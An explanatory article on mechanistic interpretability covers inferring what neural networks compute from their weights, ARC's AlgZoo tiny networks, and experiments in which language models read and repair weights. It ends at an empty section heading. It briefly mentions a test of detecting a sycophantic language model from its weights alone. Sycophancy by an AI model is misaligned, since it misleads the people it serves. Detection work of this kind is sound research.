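# Inferring circuit function from trained network weights

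## What it means to read a network's function from its weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps over many examples until the network does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The resulting procedure exists only as a list of numbers, which may have ten entries or a trillion.

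Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure a trained network follows by examining its weights, which are the same for every input, and its activations, which are the values its units take on a particular input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares access to both with having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that these numbers still do not let anyone predict how a language model will respond to a new prompt.

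Weights seem a better place to start than activations, because a record of activations covers only the inputs somebody tried, while the weights determine how the network responds to every input. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program. They also note that researchers studying artificial networks have an advantage over neuroscientists, since a map of a brain's wiring shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or whether a connection excites or inhibits.

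Context makes it harder to read a network's function from its weights. A network often responds differently to the same stimulus depending on a cue, earlier inputs or the surrounding text, even though its weights stay the same. What can a reader learn about these varying responses from fixed weights?

### One stimulus, two responses

A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity. A common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, any stack of layers would collapse into a single matrix, and one could read the network by multiplying its weight matrices together.

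For example, a network might have one hidden unit between its input and output. The unit receives a stimulus x and a context cue c, and computes h = ReLU(x − 2c). The network outputs 3h, so its three weights are 1, −2 and 3.

| Stimulus x | Cue c | x − 2c | h | Output | Change in output per small unit of change in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

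With x = 1, the output is 3 when the cue is absent and 0 when it is present. The last column gives the effective connection from x to the output, which is the influence x has for a given input once the nonlinearity has switched the hidden unit on or off. It is 3 without the cue and 0 with it, although the weights are the same. Multiplying the weights along each path would give 3 for the stimulus and −6 for the cue, and would wrongly predict an output of −3 in the second row.

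The weights still fully determine what this small network computes. Its output is 3(x − 2c) when x exceeds 2c, and zero otherwise. The reader needs to know not only the sizes of the weights but also when the unit is on, which for one unit is given by a single inequality. Thirty ReLU units have over a billion possible on-off patterns, each with its own effective connections, although a trained network may reach only a small fraction of them.

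Voss and colleagues encountered this in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its units detect object boundaries by responding to a change between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. Fine-texture units two layers back excite a boundary detector in some images and inhibit it in others. The researchers multiplied the weight matrices of neighbouring layers and ignored the nonlinearities between them, a procedure they call expanding the weights. The two effects cancelled in the product, so the fine-texture units appeared to have hardly any influence on the boundary detectors. The same cancellation occurs in a simpler function, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which is the distance between a and b. The expanded weight from a is 1 − 1 = 0, but the output rises with a when a is larger than b and falls with a when a is smaller.

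### Networks with memory, and transformers

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and feeds its units' values back into itself through the same weights at every step. In the simplest form, the vector of hidden values at time t is h(t) = ReLU(W h(t−1) + U x(t)), where the matrix W holds the connections among the hidden units and U holds those from the input. An earlier input can act as the cue c here, because it affects h(t−1), which can push a unit below or above its threshold when the next input arrives. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, use the term "contextual variable" for anything that modifies the mapping from stimulus to output. Their example is a task in which a cue determines which of two stimulus features the subject has to judge.

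Some recurrent networks have a matrix W that is far simpler than its number of entries suggests. The simplest case is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors m and n. Multiplying the current activity by this matrix computes the activity's overlap with n and outputs m scaled by that overlap. For example, if m = (2, 1) and n = (1, −1), the matrix has rows (2, −2) and (1, −1), and its four weights perform this single operation. Activity of (3, 1) has an overlap of 3 − 1 = 2 with n, so the output is (4, 2). Activity of (2, 2) has no overlap with n, so the output is zero. Ostojic and Fusi note that in a linear network, the geometry of such input and output vectors fully specifies what the network does. This is not guaranteed in a nonlinear network.

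Transformers, the design behind current language models, work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Two kinds of layer then alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from one position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, using a wide row of hidden units with a nonlinearity. Every layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding the result. A last matrix turns the final stream into a score for each possible next token.

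Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, multiplying the matrix with which an early layer writes by the matrix with which a later one reads gives a direct connection between the two, however many layers lie between them. They call this product a virtual weight. Attention heads bring back the problem of context. One fixed matrix determines what a head would copy from a position, while another helps determine how much it copies from each position in a given text. The effect of a virtual weight that runs through a head therefore depends on the attention pattern for that text.

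### Units that stand for several things

To interpret a connection, one has to know what it connects. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the natural parts of a network are features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, either a single unit or a combination of units, that represents a recognisable property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The paper defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them.

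Units and features often don't correspond one to one. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. In the same network, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and found that the next layer spreads this car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition. It lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, with little interference as long as the features, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together.

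Weights are considerably harder to read when units have several meanings. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Finding the features first only partly helps, because features that share the dimensions of the residual stream also acquire interference weights, which are virtual weights that do nothing useful or do harm.

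### Why a large weight need not matter

Even without superposition, the size of a weight means little by itself. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. With α = 100, the little network above becomes h = ReLU(100x − 200c) with output 0.03h, which gives the same answer as before for every input. But the outgoing weight, which was the largest in the network at 3, is now the smallest by a factor of more than three thousand.

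Reordering the hidden units in a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many more of these symmetries. In an attention head, for example, any invertible matrix can be applied to the query matrix without changing the attention pattern, provided that a matching change to the key matrix cancels it. The pattern depends only on the product of the two matrices, which is a good reason to interpret the product rather than either matrix alone.

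A network can also have weights that its function doesn't require. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes how to add weights without changing a network's output, either by inserting units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, or by duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Weights can change freely, too, in directions that the input data never occupy. If one pixel is black (zero) in every image, the weight on that pixel can be enormous without affecting the output until an image arrives in which the pixel is white.

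Rescaling and reordering don't change the products along whole paths, 3 and −6 in the example, so a careful reader can resolve these ambiguities by comparing products or fixing a common scale first. Neither method helps with gating, which the products don't capture, or with the larger difficulty that Zhong, Liu and colleagues documented in *The Clock and the Pizza*, where small changes in the training set-up produce a different algorithm for the same task.

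### Raw weights, weights between features, learned parts

The most direct method is to read the trained weights without changing them. Researchers had long displayed the first-layer weights of vision networks as small images, since those weights apply directly to the colours of pixels. In 2020 and 2021, Olah, Cammarata, Voss and their collaborators published a series of articles on InceptionV1 in the online journal Distill. They read the weights between hidden layers as images too, and then rebuilt a family of curve detectors by hand.

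InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5 × 5 grid that links an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later detector responds when the early one finds a matching piece of curve at each point along it. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along that same curve, and in detectors for other orientations the whole pattern is rotated to match. These weights are about as easy to read as weights get, but each grid is the product of two successive convolutions with a ReLU between them that the researchers ignored, and they left a long tail of smaller weights unexplained.

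Even here, Voss and colleagues relied on activations as well as weights. To interpret the weights, they had to know what the units at either end of a connection respond to, and they learned this largely from feature visualisation, which constructs an image that strongly activates a unit. They compare this to naming the variables in a decompiled program.

Reading raw weights reveals much less in language models. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that reading them one by one assumes the individual weight is the right unit of analysis, which superposition gives strong reason to doubt. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights by having a language model write short descriptions of when each one matters. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small transformer, only 0.4% of the nonzero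 weights they sampled had a description that held up reliably on new text.

A different approach re-expresses the weights as connections between features. It often uses a transcoder, a substitute for an MLP layer that has many more units and is trained so that only a few are active at once. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) write the influence of one transcoder feature on a later one as the product of two factors. The first is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input. The second, called a virtual weight, is the overlap between the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later feature reads. It is the same for every input, so it can be read without any data. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses weights of this kind to recover a graph of concepts from a vision transformer.

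Golimblevskaia and colleagues count a connection as meaningful only if it is far larger than the others, and they warn that even these connections do not always hold across contexts. They therefore run the model on each candidate token and keep only the tokens that activate the feature. For features that depend on context, they also use activations.

Parameter decomposition looks for new units within the weights instead of analysing the weights as given or relying on ready-made features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses optimisation to split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces that must add up to the original, with as few as possible needed for any one input. There may be more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which an ordinary matrix factorisation does not allow. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) seeks pieces with similar downstream effects, so that the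 nonlinearities affect the split, and then groups them into larger components. Context enters through which pieces each input uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim raise the concern that the pieces may reflect the pressures of the decomposition procedure instead of the network's computation.

### Checking a reading

Plausible explanations of what weights do are easy to invent, so checking an explanation matters as much as finding one. The most common check is ablation, which means removing or shrinking a weight or unit and seeing what changes. In the gating example, removing the weight from the cue has no effect when c = 0, but changes the output from 0 to 3 when c = 1 and x = 1. An ablation can therefore miss what a weight does if it is tried on the wrong inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim account for this by removing a weight everywhere, then restoring it only in the passages where its description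 applies, and then only in the others. If the description is good, the first restoration recovers the lost performance and the second recovers little of it. Ablation can also understate what a part does because other components of a language model sometimes take over the function of the one that researchers switched off, as Quanta Magazine reports.

Predicting what an edit will do is more demanding. Olah and colleagues' criterion is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights change. If the cue's weight goes from −2 to −0.5, the output for x = 1 and c = 1 should rise from 0 to 1.5. Someone with a wrong account of the circuit will usually mispredict the size of the change, and often its direction.

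Researchers can also test an explanation by using it alone to write new weights, without the trained ones. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for InceptionV1's curve detectors by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. When they showed it synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, they found that its units approximate those in InceptionV1. This match is good evidence that the explanation includes everything essential for detecting curves. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the network actually performs, because two different mechanisms can produce similar responses.

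The strictest check is to calculate a number without running the network. The goal in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of very small trained models, is a "mechanistic estimate" of a model's accuracy, deduced from the model's structure instead of by counting successes on sample inputs. A similar estimate is possible for the gating network's average output. Suppose that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3, and that the cue is present half the time. Without the cue, the average output is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. With it, the unit is off for two thirds of the range and x − 2 averages 0.5 over the rest, so the average output is 3 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.5. The overall average is therefore 2.5. Using the path products but forgetting the ReLU would give 1.5.

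## Tiny recurrent networks read weight by weight

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo in January 2026 to test how far anyone can get with that last, strictest check. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC thinks interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The AlgZoo networks it has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC more or less understands the 32-parameter network, but not the 432-parameter one it seriously worked on next.

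The task is designed so that the network's response to a number has to depend on the other numbers in the sequence. For example, 1.5 may be the right answer in one sequence and the wrong one in another.

The network reads n numbers, one at a time, into d hidden units that start at zero. The units follow the recurrent update given earlier, h(t) = ReLU(W h(t−1) + U x(t)). After the last number, an output matrix V converts the hidden units into one score per position, V h(n), and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. U has d weights, W has d² and V has nd. There are no biases, so the network has 10 parameters when d = 2 and n = 2, 32 when d = 4 and n = 3, and 432 when d = 16 and n = 10. ARC measures accuracy on sequences of independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

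### Ten parameters

With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC chose weights by hand so that the network always finds it. The input weights are +1 and −1, the recurrent matrix has rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and the output matrix has rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1).

| Sequence | Hidden units after the first number | Second step before the ReLU | Hidden units after the second number | Scores | Answer |
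|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | (2, 0) | (−2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | second position |
| 1, 2 | (1, 0) | (−1 + 2, 1 − 2) = (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | first position |

If the two numbers are a and b, then after the second step the first unit holds ReLU(b − a) and the second holds ReLU(a − b), so at most one is on. This is also true for negative numbers. If a is negative, it goes into the second unit as −a, and the recurrent weights then give the same two differences. The second score minus the first is always 2(a − b), which is positive exactly when b is the smaller number.

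The same second number has opposite effects depending on the first. A 1 turns on the second unit if it follows a 2, and the first unit if it follows a 0. The weights are simple enough to work out both responses without running the network.

The trained weights are messier than the hand-built ones, but ARC's argument for why they work uses little information about them. ARC first rescales the hidden units so that the input weights become exactly +1 and −1, which leaves the function unchanged. The recurrent matrix then has rows (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s lie between 0 and 1 and q and r are at least 1. The output weights have the same signs as in the hand-built version. Let D be the second score minus the first. Then D equals β times the second unit minus α times the first, for some positive α and β. The network is right when D is positive for a > b and negative for a < b.

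When a is positive, the first unit is on at the end if b is greater than pa, and the second is on if b is less than ra, which leaves three cases.

| Second number b | Units on at the end | D |
|---|---|---|
| below pa | second only | β(ra − b) |
| between pa and ra | both | (αp + βr)a − (α + β)b |
| above ra | first only | −α(b − pa) |

In the top row, b is less than a because p is at most 1, and D is correctly positive. In the bottom row, b is greater than a and D is correctly negative. The exact sizes of the weights matter only in the middle row, which contains the line a = b, where the right answer changes. In that row, the network is exactly right only if αp + βr equals α + β. A negative a gives three more regions of the same kind, with q and s in place of r and p.

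The network's accuracy depends on how closely the coefficients of a and b match in the two middle regions. ARC found that they agree to about 1 part in 2,048 in both. The network therefore switches its answer along a line very slightly tilted away from a = b, and it errs only on pairs that fall between the two lines. Because a = b has a slope of 45 degrees, a mismatch of 1/2,048 tilts the switching line by half that many radians. The errors fall in two wedges, one for positive a and one for negative a, with a combined angle of 1/2,048 radians. Pairs of standard normal draws are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the predicted error rate is 1/2,048 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to this.

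This is an unusually good result for a reading of weights because it gives both the frequency and the location of the network's errors. A test on 1,000 random pairs would have about a 93% chance of finding no errors, and so of revealing nothing about where they are.

### What ARC counts as an explanation

For ARC, explaining a trained model means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. Even a guess of 10% accuracy for a model that chooses among ten positions qualifies, though it is a very poor estimate. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

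One way to judge the estimate is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling runs the network on random sequences and counts the correct answers, and the squared error of its estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of sequences. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic procedure, given suitable advice about the model, does at least as well as sampling for any amount of computation. The ten-parameter argument does far better, since a handful of operations gives it a precision that would take tens of thousands of samples. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many versions of a model, made by adding noise to its weights or retraining it from different random starts.

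The other, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. If a check was equally likely to go either way, its result adds one bit. Two quantities that agree to 1 part in 2,048 add 11 bits, since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy after the explanation. Training selected these weights from many possible ones, so it can account for some coincidence, also measurable in bits. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits that training can account for.

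For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent ones, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four outer regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. By the derivation above, the four comparisons already follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights, so 36 might be a fairer total. ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of selection, because training probably had to push the coefficients that close together. ARC does not measure this amount independently, so this is the weakest part of the argument.

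The bit count rules out explaining a deeper network by checking every case. ARC analyzed the small network almost by brute force, going through the linear regions and checking each one. In a deeper network, the number of regions grows exponentially. Sixteen units over ten steps allow up to 2 to the power of 160 on-off patterns, and even if only a tiny fraction occur, checking them one by one would take more bits than the weights contain. The resulting list would be correct, but no shorter or more informative than the network.

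### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, and ARC already considers it too deep for a fully brute-force explanation to be acceptable. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights so that one calculation could cover several regions. They produced two estimates of the accuracy, one requiring less computation than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand this network than the smaller one, but they learned enough to write an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

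With sixteen units and ten numbers, the third network has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. Here ARC gave up on listing regions and looked for recognisable quantities in the hidden units. The clearest case involves neurons 2 and 4 (the numbering starts at 0). After rescaling, neuron 2 has an input weight of about 0 and recurrent weights of about +1 from itself and from neuron 4. Neuron 4 has an input weight of about +1 and recurrent weights of about −1 from the same two neurons. The weights from the other fourteen neurons are close to zero, so the pair can be studied alone:

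n2(t) = ReLU(n2(t−1) + n4(t−1))

n4(t) = ReLU(x(t) − n2(t−1) − n4(t−1))

Let m(t) be the sum of the two neurons at step t. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the first equation simplifies to n2(t) = m(t−1). In the second, ReLU(x − m) equals max(x, m) − m, so n4(t) = max(x(t), m(t−1)) − m(t−1). Adding the two equations gives m(t) = max(x(t), m(t−1)). Since m starts at zero, m(t) is the largest number so far, or zero if no positive number has arrived. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

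| Step | Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 4 does not respond to the 2 at the third step, because a 3 has already arrived. If the 2 had come directly after the 1, the response would have been 1. Two input weights and four recurrent weights, plus the absence of other strong connections, are enough to predict how this pair of neurons responds to any number in any context.

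Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 subtracts the latest number from the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same with the older maximum stored in neuron 2, so it leaves out the number just before the latest one. Neuron 1 combines all four to get a maximum that leaves out the number before that. These leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task because leaving out a position changes the maximum only if that position holds the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

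ARC used the idea to build a complete network by hand, which computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But it has 22 hidden neurons, six more than the trained network, so the trained network cannot be a copy of it. ARC also found no counterpart for most of the trained network's neurons in the hand-built one.

Two problems kept the analysis from going further. Only five of the sixteen neurons have few enough strong connections to be read this way, and most of the other eleven receive substantial input from many neurons. The readings are also approximate. Reading a weight as "about +1" is harmless in neuron 2, but neuron 1 depends on four neurons whose readings are already approximate, and the errors grow with more complicated neurons. ARC did not work out how large the errors become. As a result, it can describe much of what five neurons do, but it cannot deduce from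 the weights that the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%.

Two readers made some progress on the model after its release. One found that the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The other set every input to zero except the two largest, and accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the errors come from the other eight numbers. With these simplified inputs, the on-off pattern of the units is fairly stable, so for each pair of positions the two numbers can take, one can fix the pattern and multiply the remaining steps into a single matrix of effective connections. The matrices behave very differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. However, both readers relied on observing the network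 as it ran, and neither reported an accuracy estimate based on the weights alone.

### Is the standard too strict?

Sampling is hard to beat on networks this small because it takes so little computation. Running the 432-parameter network on one sequence takes about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand sequences take about 29 million, which is trivial for a laptop, and give the accuracy to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. An analyst who could explain every neuron in words would still do worse than sampling unless that understanding produced an equally precise estimate with as little computation. ARC says that matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major research breakthrough.

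The account of neurons 2 and 4 is more than enough for many purposes. It makes definite predictions about context, and these are useful even though eleven other neurons are hard to interpret. This part of the network is well understood by the standard that Olah and colleagues set, which is predicting what happens when someone changes a weight.

There is still a good case for the strict version, because an incomplete explanation can be convincing. The hand-built network solves the task with a clear method, and some of its parts appear in the trained network, but it doesn't explain why the trained network fails on nearly one sequence in twenty. Anyone who wants to know about rare failures needs that explanation. In practice, ARC wants to estimate the probability of rare events, which sampling does badly because almost every sample misses them.

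The standard also doesn't require a description of the network that a person could follow, which is part of what most people mean by understanding. An algorithm could estimate accuracy very well without providing one. ARC accepts this, and describes its programme as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as interpretability. An average over random sequences also doesn't directly show how the network will treat a particular number in a particular context. It seems best to apply the standard only to claims of full understanding, and to judge partial readings by the specific responses they predict.

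It is less clear whether the failure at 432 parameters makes success on larger models less likely. ARC regards fully understanding networks like these as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. But a clean solution takes 22 neurons and this network has 16, so some of its untidiness may come from having too few neurons. A larger network might compute the same thing more legibly.

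### Language models as readers of weights

ARC's analyses took the work of several researchers. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three collaborators reported in a blog post that a general-purpose language model could do some reading of this kind without special training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked in ordinary English what a network did, how to repair it, or what weights a new network should have. They called this weight-space programming. In most of the reading tests, Astra could not run the network.

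In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to Kundu, the original post mostly reports one to four attempts per test, with no stated grading rules and no controls for lucky guesses. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment, ran three to five attempts on most networks, and mixed in ten untrained networks to see whether Claude would invent a purpose for them. Claude identified all ten as untrained.

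| Test | GPT-6 Astra, original study | Claude Opus 5.5, Kundu |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a small network plays | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts, 3 of 4 games |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Name the language a small transformer learned from | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Pick the sycophantic one of two language models, from weights alone | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
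| Repair a failing control network in one reply | 100% success after the edit | 99.9–100% on one task, 67.7–85.6% on another |

The two studies used different networks and games, so the columns can't be used to rank the two models. They are more useful for seeing which kinds of question a language model can answer from weights. The sycophancy result, for example, may be partly due to an easier set-up. Kundu gave Claude the models' vocabulary and the matrix that encodes it, and it is unclear whether Astra had them. There were also only three pairs of models, with two similar attempts on each.

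Kundu's game-playing networks had 13,586 weights and took the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory as input. Claude's correct answers relied on which actions the output layer favoured and which few bytes had unusually large weights. Kundu checked the bytes Claude singled out against the actual sizes of the weights, and they matched almost exactly. To recognise Breakout from the importance of byte 99, Claude also had to know that Breakout keeps the ball's horizontal position there, which it knew from published memory maps. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude also found the prominent bytes but had no map that fitted them, and it got the game wrong in all five main attempts.

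In other tests, the network's shape misled Claude. Kundu took networks trained on four simple control tasks and padded them with unused inputs and outputs so that they all had the same shape. The first padding happened to reproduce the shape of LunarLander, a standard task in which a spacecraft must land between two flags, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. After Kundu changed the padding, 21 of 28 answers named a different benchmark that happened to have the new shape. None of those 21 mentioned padding or unused inputs, although the weights contained evidence of them. The other seven did, and all seven were correct.

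Claude's five correct answers about training language are even weaker evidence of ability than they seem, because it answered "English" all 15 times. It did much better on a question about mechanism in the same transformers. Each transformer had one attention head that strongly copied earlier text, and Claude included that head in its answer in every run, using only products of weight matrices.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated these two abilities more directly. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters as text, with no code, calculator or class names. Claude recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs, and identified a real pattern in the output weights that separates the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs,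 which doesn't change how the network processes an image. Claude found the vehicle group at its new positions but still named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and all nine class pairs it interpreted were wrong. For example, it labelled the truck class as horse.

The same thing happened with a classifier of satellite images that was 99.57% accurate. Claude correctly linked a "dark green" feature to one output, but concluded that the output meant "frog" when it meant trees. Claude was often impressive when the conclusion followed from arithmetic. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, because certain stored variances were near 0.729. The usual software keeps nine tenths of the old value at each update, and 0.9 cubed is 0.729.

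Most of Ahmed's conditions had a single run, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader. The results leave open whether a language model with a calculator would also fail, but they show that correctly naming a famous dataset is poor evidence that the reader followed the computation. Ahmed proposes a better test in which the model is given a network and one specific input and asked for the exact output scores. This is a larger version of the calculation in the first table above.

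Repairs seem to offer stronger evidence, because an edited network either works or doesn't. Kundu trained a network for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The network always pushed right, and the car never got out. Claude saw the network's weights, the task's source code and one recorded episode, and had to propose edits without testing them. It correctly identified that the output layer always favoured pushing right and that the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. All five edits worked in at least 99.9% of 1,024 episodes.

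But the edits all replaced the learned circuit instead of repairing it. Each used a textbook solution, turning one hidden unit into a detector of the car's direction, tanh(1000v) for velocity v, and connecting it to the output so that the car always pushes the way it is moving. A second network, for LunarLander, made the lander hover and never land. Claude correctly said that this network responded strongly to vertical speed and hardly at all to height, then rebuilt a published landing program inside it from memory. Across the two tasks, nine of the ten edits switched the trained units off, and the tenth overrode them. A successful edit therefore shows that Claude can write a working controller in weights, which is hard to do without testing, but it is only weak evidence of how well Claude understood the weights it replaced.

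In the most widely reported experiment, the language model could observe the network as it ran. Astra raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on a set of 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1% after a limited number of practice runs. In Kundu's version, which used the same small model, problems and number of practice runs, the score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, said in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments of this kind by people.

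The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced this to one direction in the activations written by two middle layers and removed that direction. Claude instead edited the output scores. It scaled them all down, lowered the score for "Wait", the word the model kept repeating, and raised the score for the marker that ends its reasoning. Scaling down the scores is equivalent to making the model choose its words more randomly, and Kundu found that this alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Every answer the unedited model finished was already correct, so both edits helped the model finish its answers but added no mathematical ability. On a second small model that rarely gets stuck in loops, neither Astra nor Claude found an edit that helped.

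## Recurrent networks whose weights contain a few strong patterns

Most neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network receive substantial input from many others, so ARC could not interpret them one at a time. Theoretical neuroscientists study recurrent networks with hundreds or thousands of units as models of the brain, and they rarely try to interpret single connections. Many instead look for a few patterns spread across the whole weight matrix.

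*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) develops a theory of networks whose recurrent matrix is the sum of a random part and a low-rank part. The theory uses only the overall strength of the random part. The low-rank part is the sum of a few rank-one matrices, each with its own reading vector n and writing vector m. The theory predicts the network's average behaviour from how these vectors overlap with one another and with the input.

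The patterns are almost invisible in the individual weights. In a network of N units, the rank-one part contributes m_i n_j / N to the weight from unit j to unit i, while the random part contributes a number of order 1/√N. One of the simulated networks has 3,500 units. If the random strength and the vector entries are all around 1, the random part of a typical weight is about 0.017 and the structured part is about 0.0003, roughly sixty times smaller. But summed over 3,500 units, the two parts contribute about equally to each unit's input. The structured input follows the pattern m across the network, while the random input varies haphazardly from unit to unit, so most of the random input cancels in an output that sums over all units.

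### How two overlaps determine the response

Each unit i has a total input x_i and an activity tanh(x_i). The function tanh is S-shaped, steepest at zero and nearly flat close to its limits of −1 and 1. With a single rank-one part and a constant stimulus that gives unit i an input I_i, the average input at equilibrium is

x_i = κ m_i + I_i,

where κ is the average of n_j tanh(x_j) over all units. The number κ measures how strongly the network's activity overlaps with n, and therefore how strongly the network writes m.

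A straight line in place of tanh makes the equation easy to solve. Suppose that every unit's activity is g times its input, where g is the gain, and ignore the random part. Let a be the average of n_j m_j, which is the overlap of the two connectivity vectors, and let b be the average of n_j I_j, which is the overlap of n with the stimulus. Then κ = g(aκ + b), and so

κ = g b / (1 − g a).

| Gain g | Fraction fed back, ga (a = 0.9) | Response κ (b = 1) |
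|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

Halving the gain g makes the response eleven times smaller, although the weights and the stimulus are the same. The stimulus first contributes gb. The recurrent weights then return a fraction ga of that contribution, then a fraction ga of what they just returned, and so on. When ga is 0.9, the total builds up to ten times the original contribution. Halving the gain lowers ga to 0.45, so the total is only about 1.8 times the original contribution, which is itself half as large.

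A contextual cue can change the gain because tanh is nonlinear. Suppose the cue adds about 0.88 to the input of half the units, chosen independently of m and n, and subtracts 0.88 from the input of the other half. The slope of tanh then falls from 1 to 0.5 in every unit, and a weak stimulus with b = 0.001 produces a response of about 0.0009 instead of 0.01. The formula fails for strong stimuli, which push the units onto the flat part of the curve even without a cue.

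Small errors in reading the weights can also matter much more in one context than in another. At full gain, estimating a as 0.85 instead of 0.9 lowers the predicted response from 10 to 6.7, an error of one third. At half gain, the same mistake changes the prediction by only about 4%.

### A network that reverses its answer

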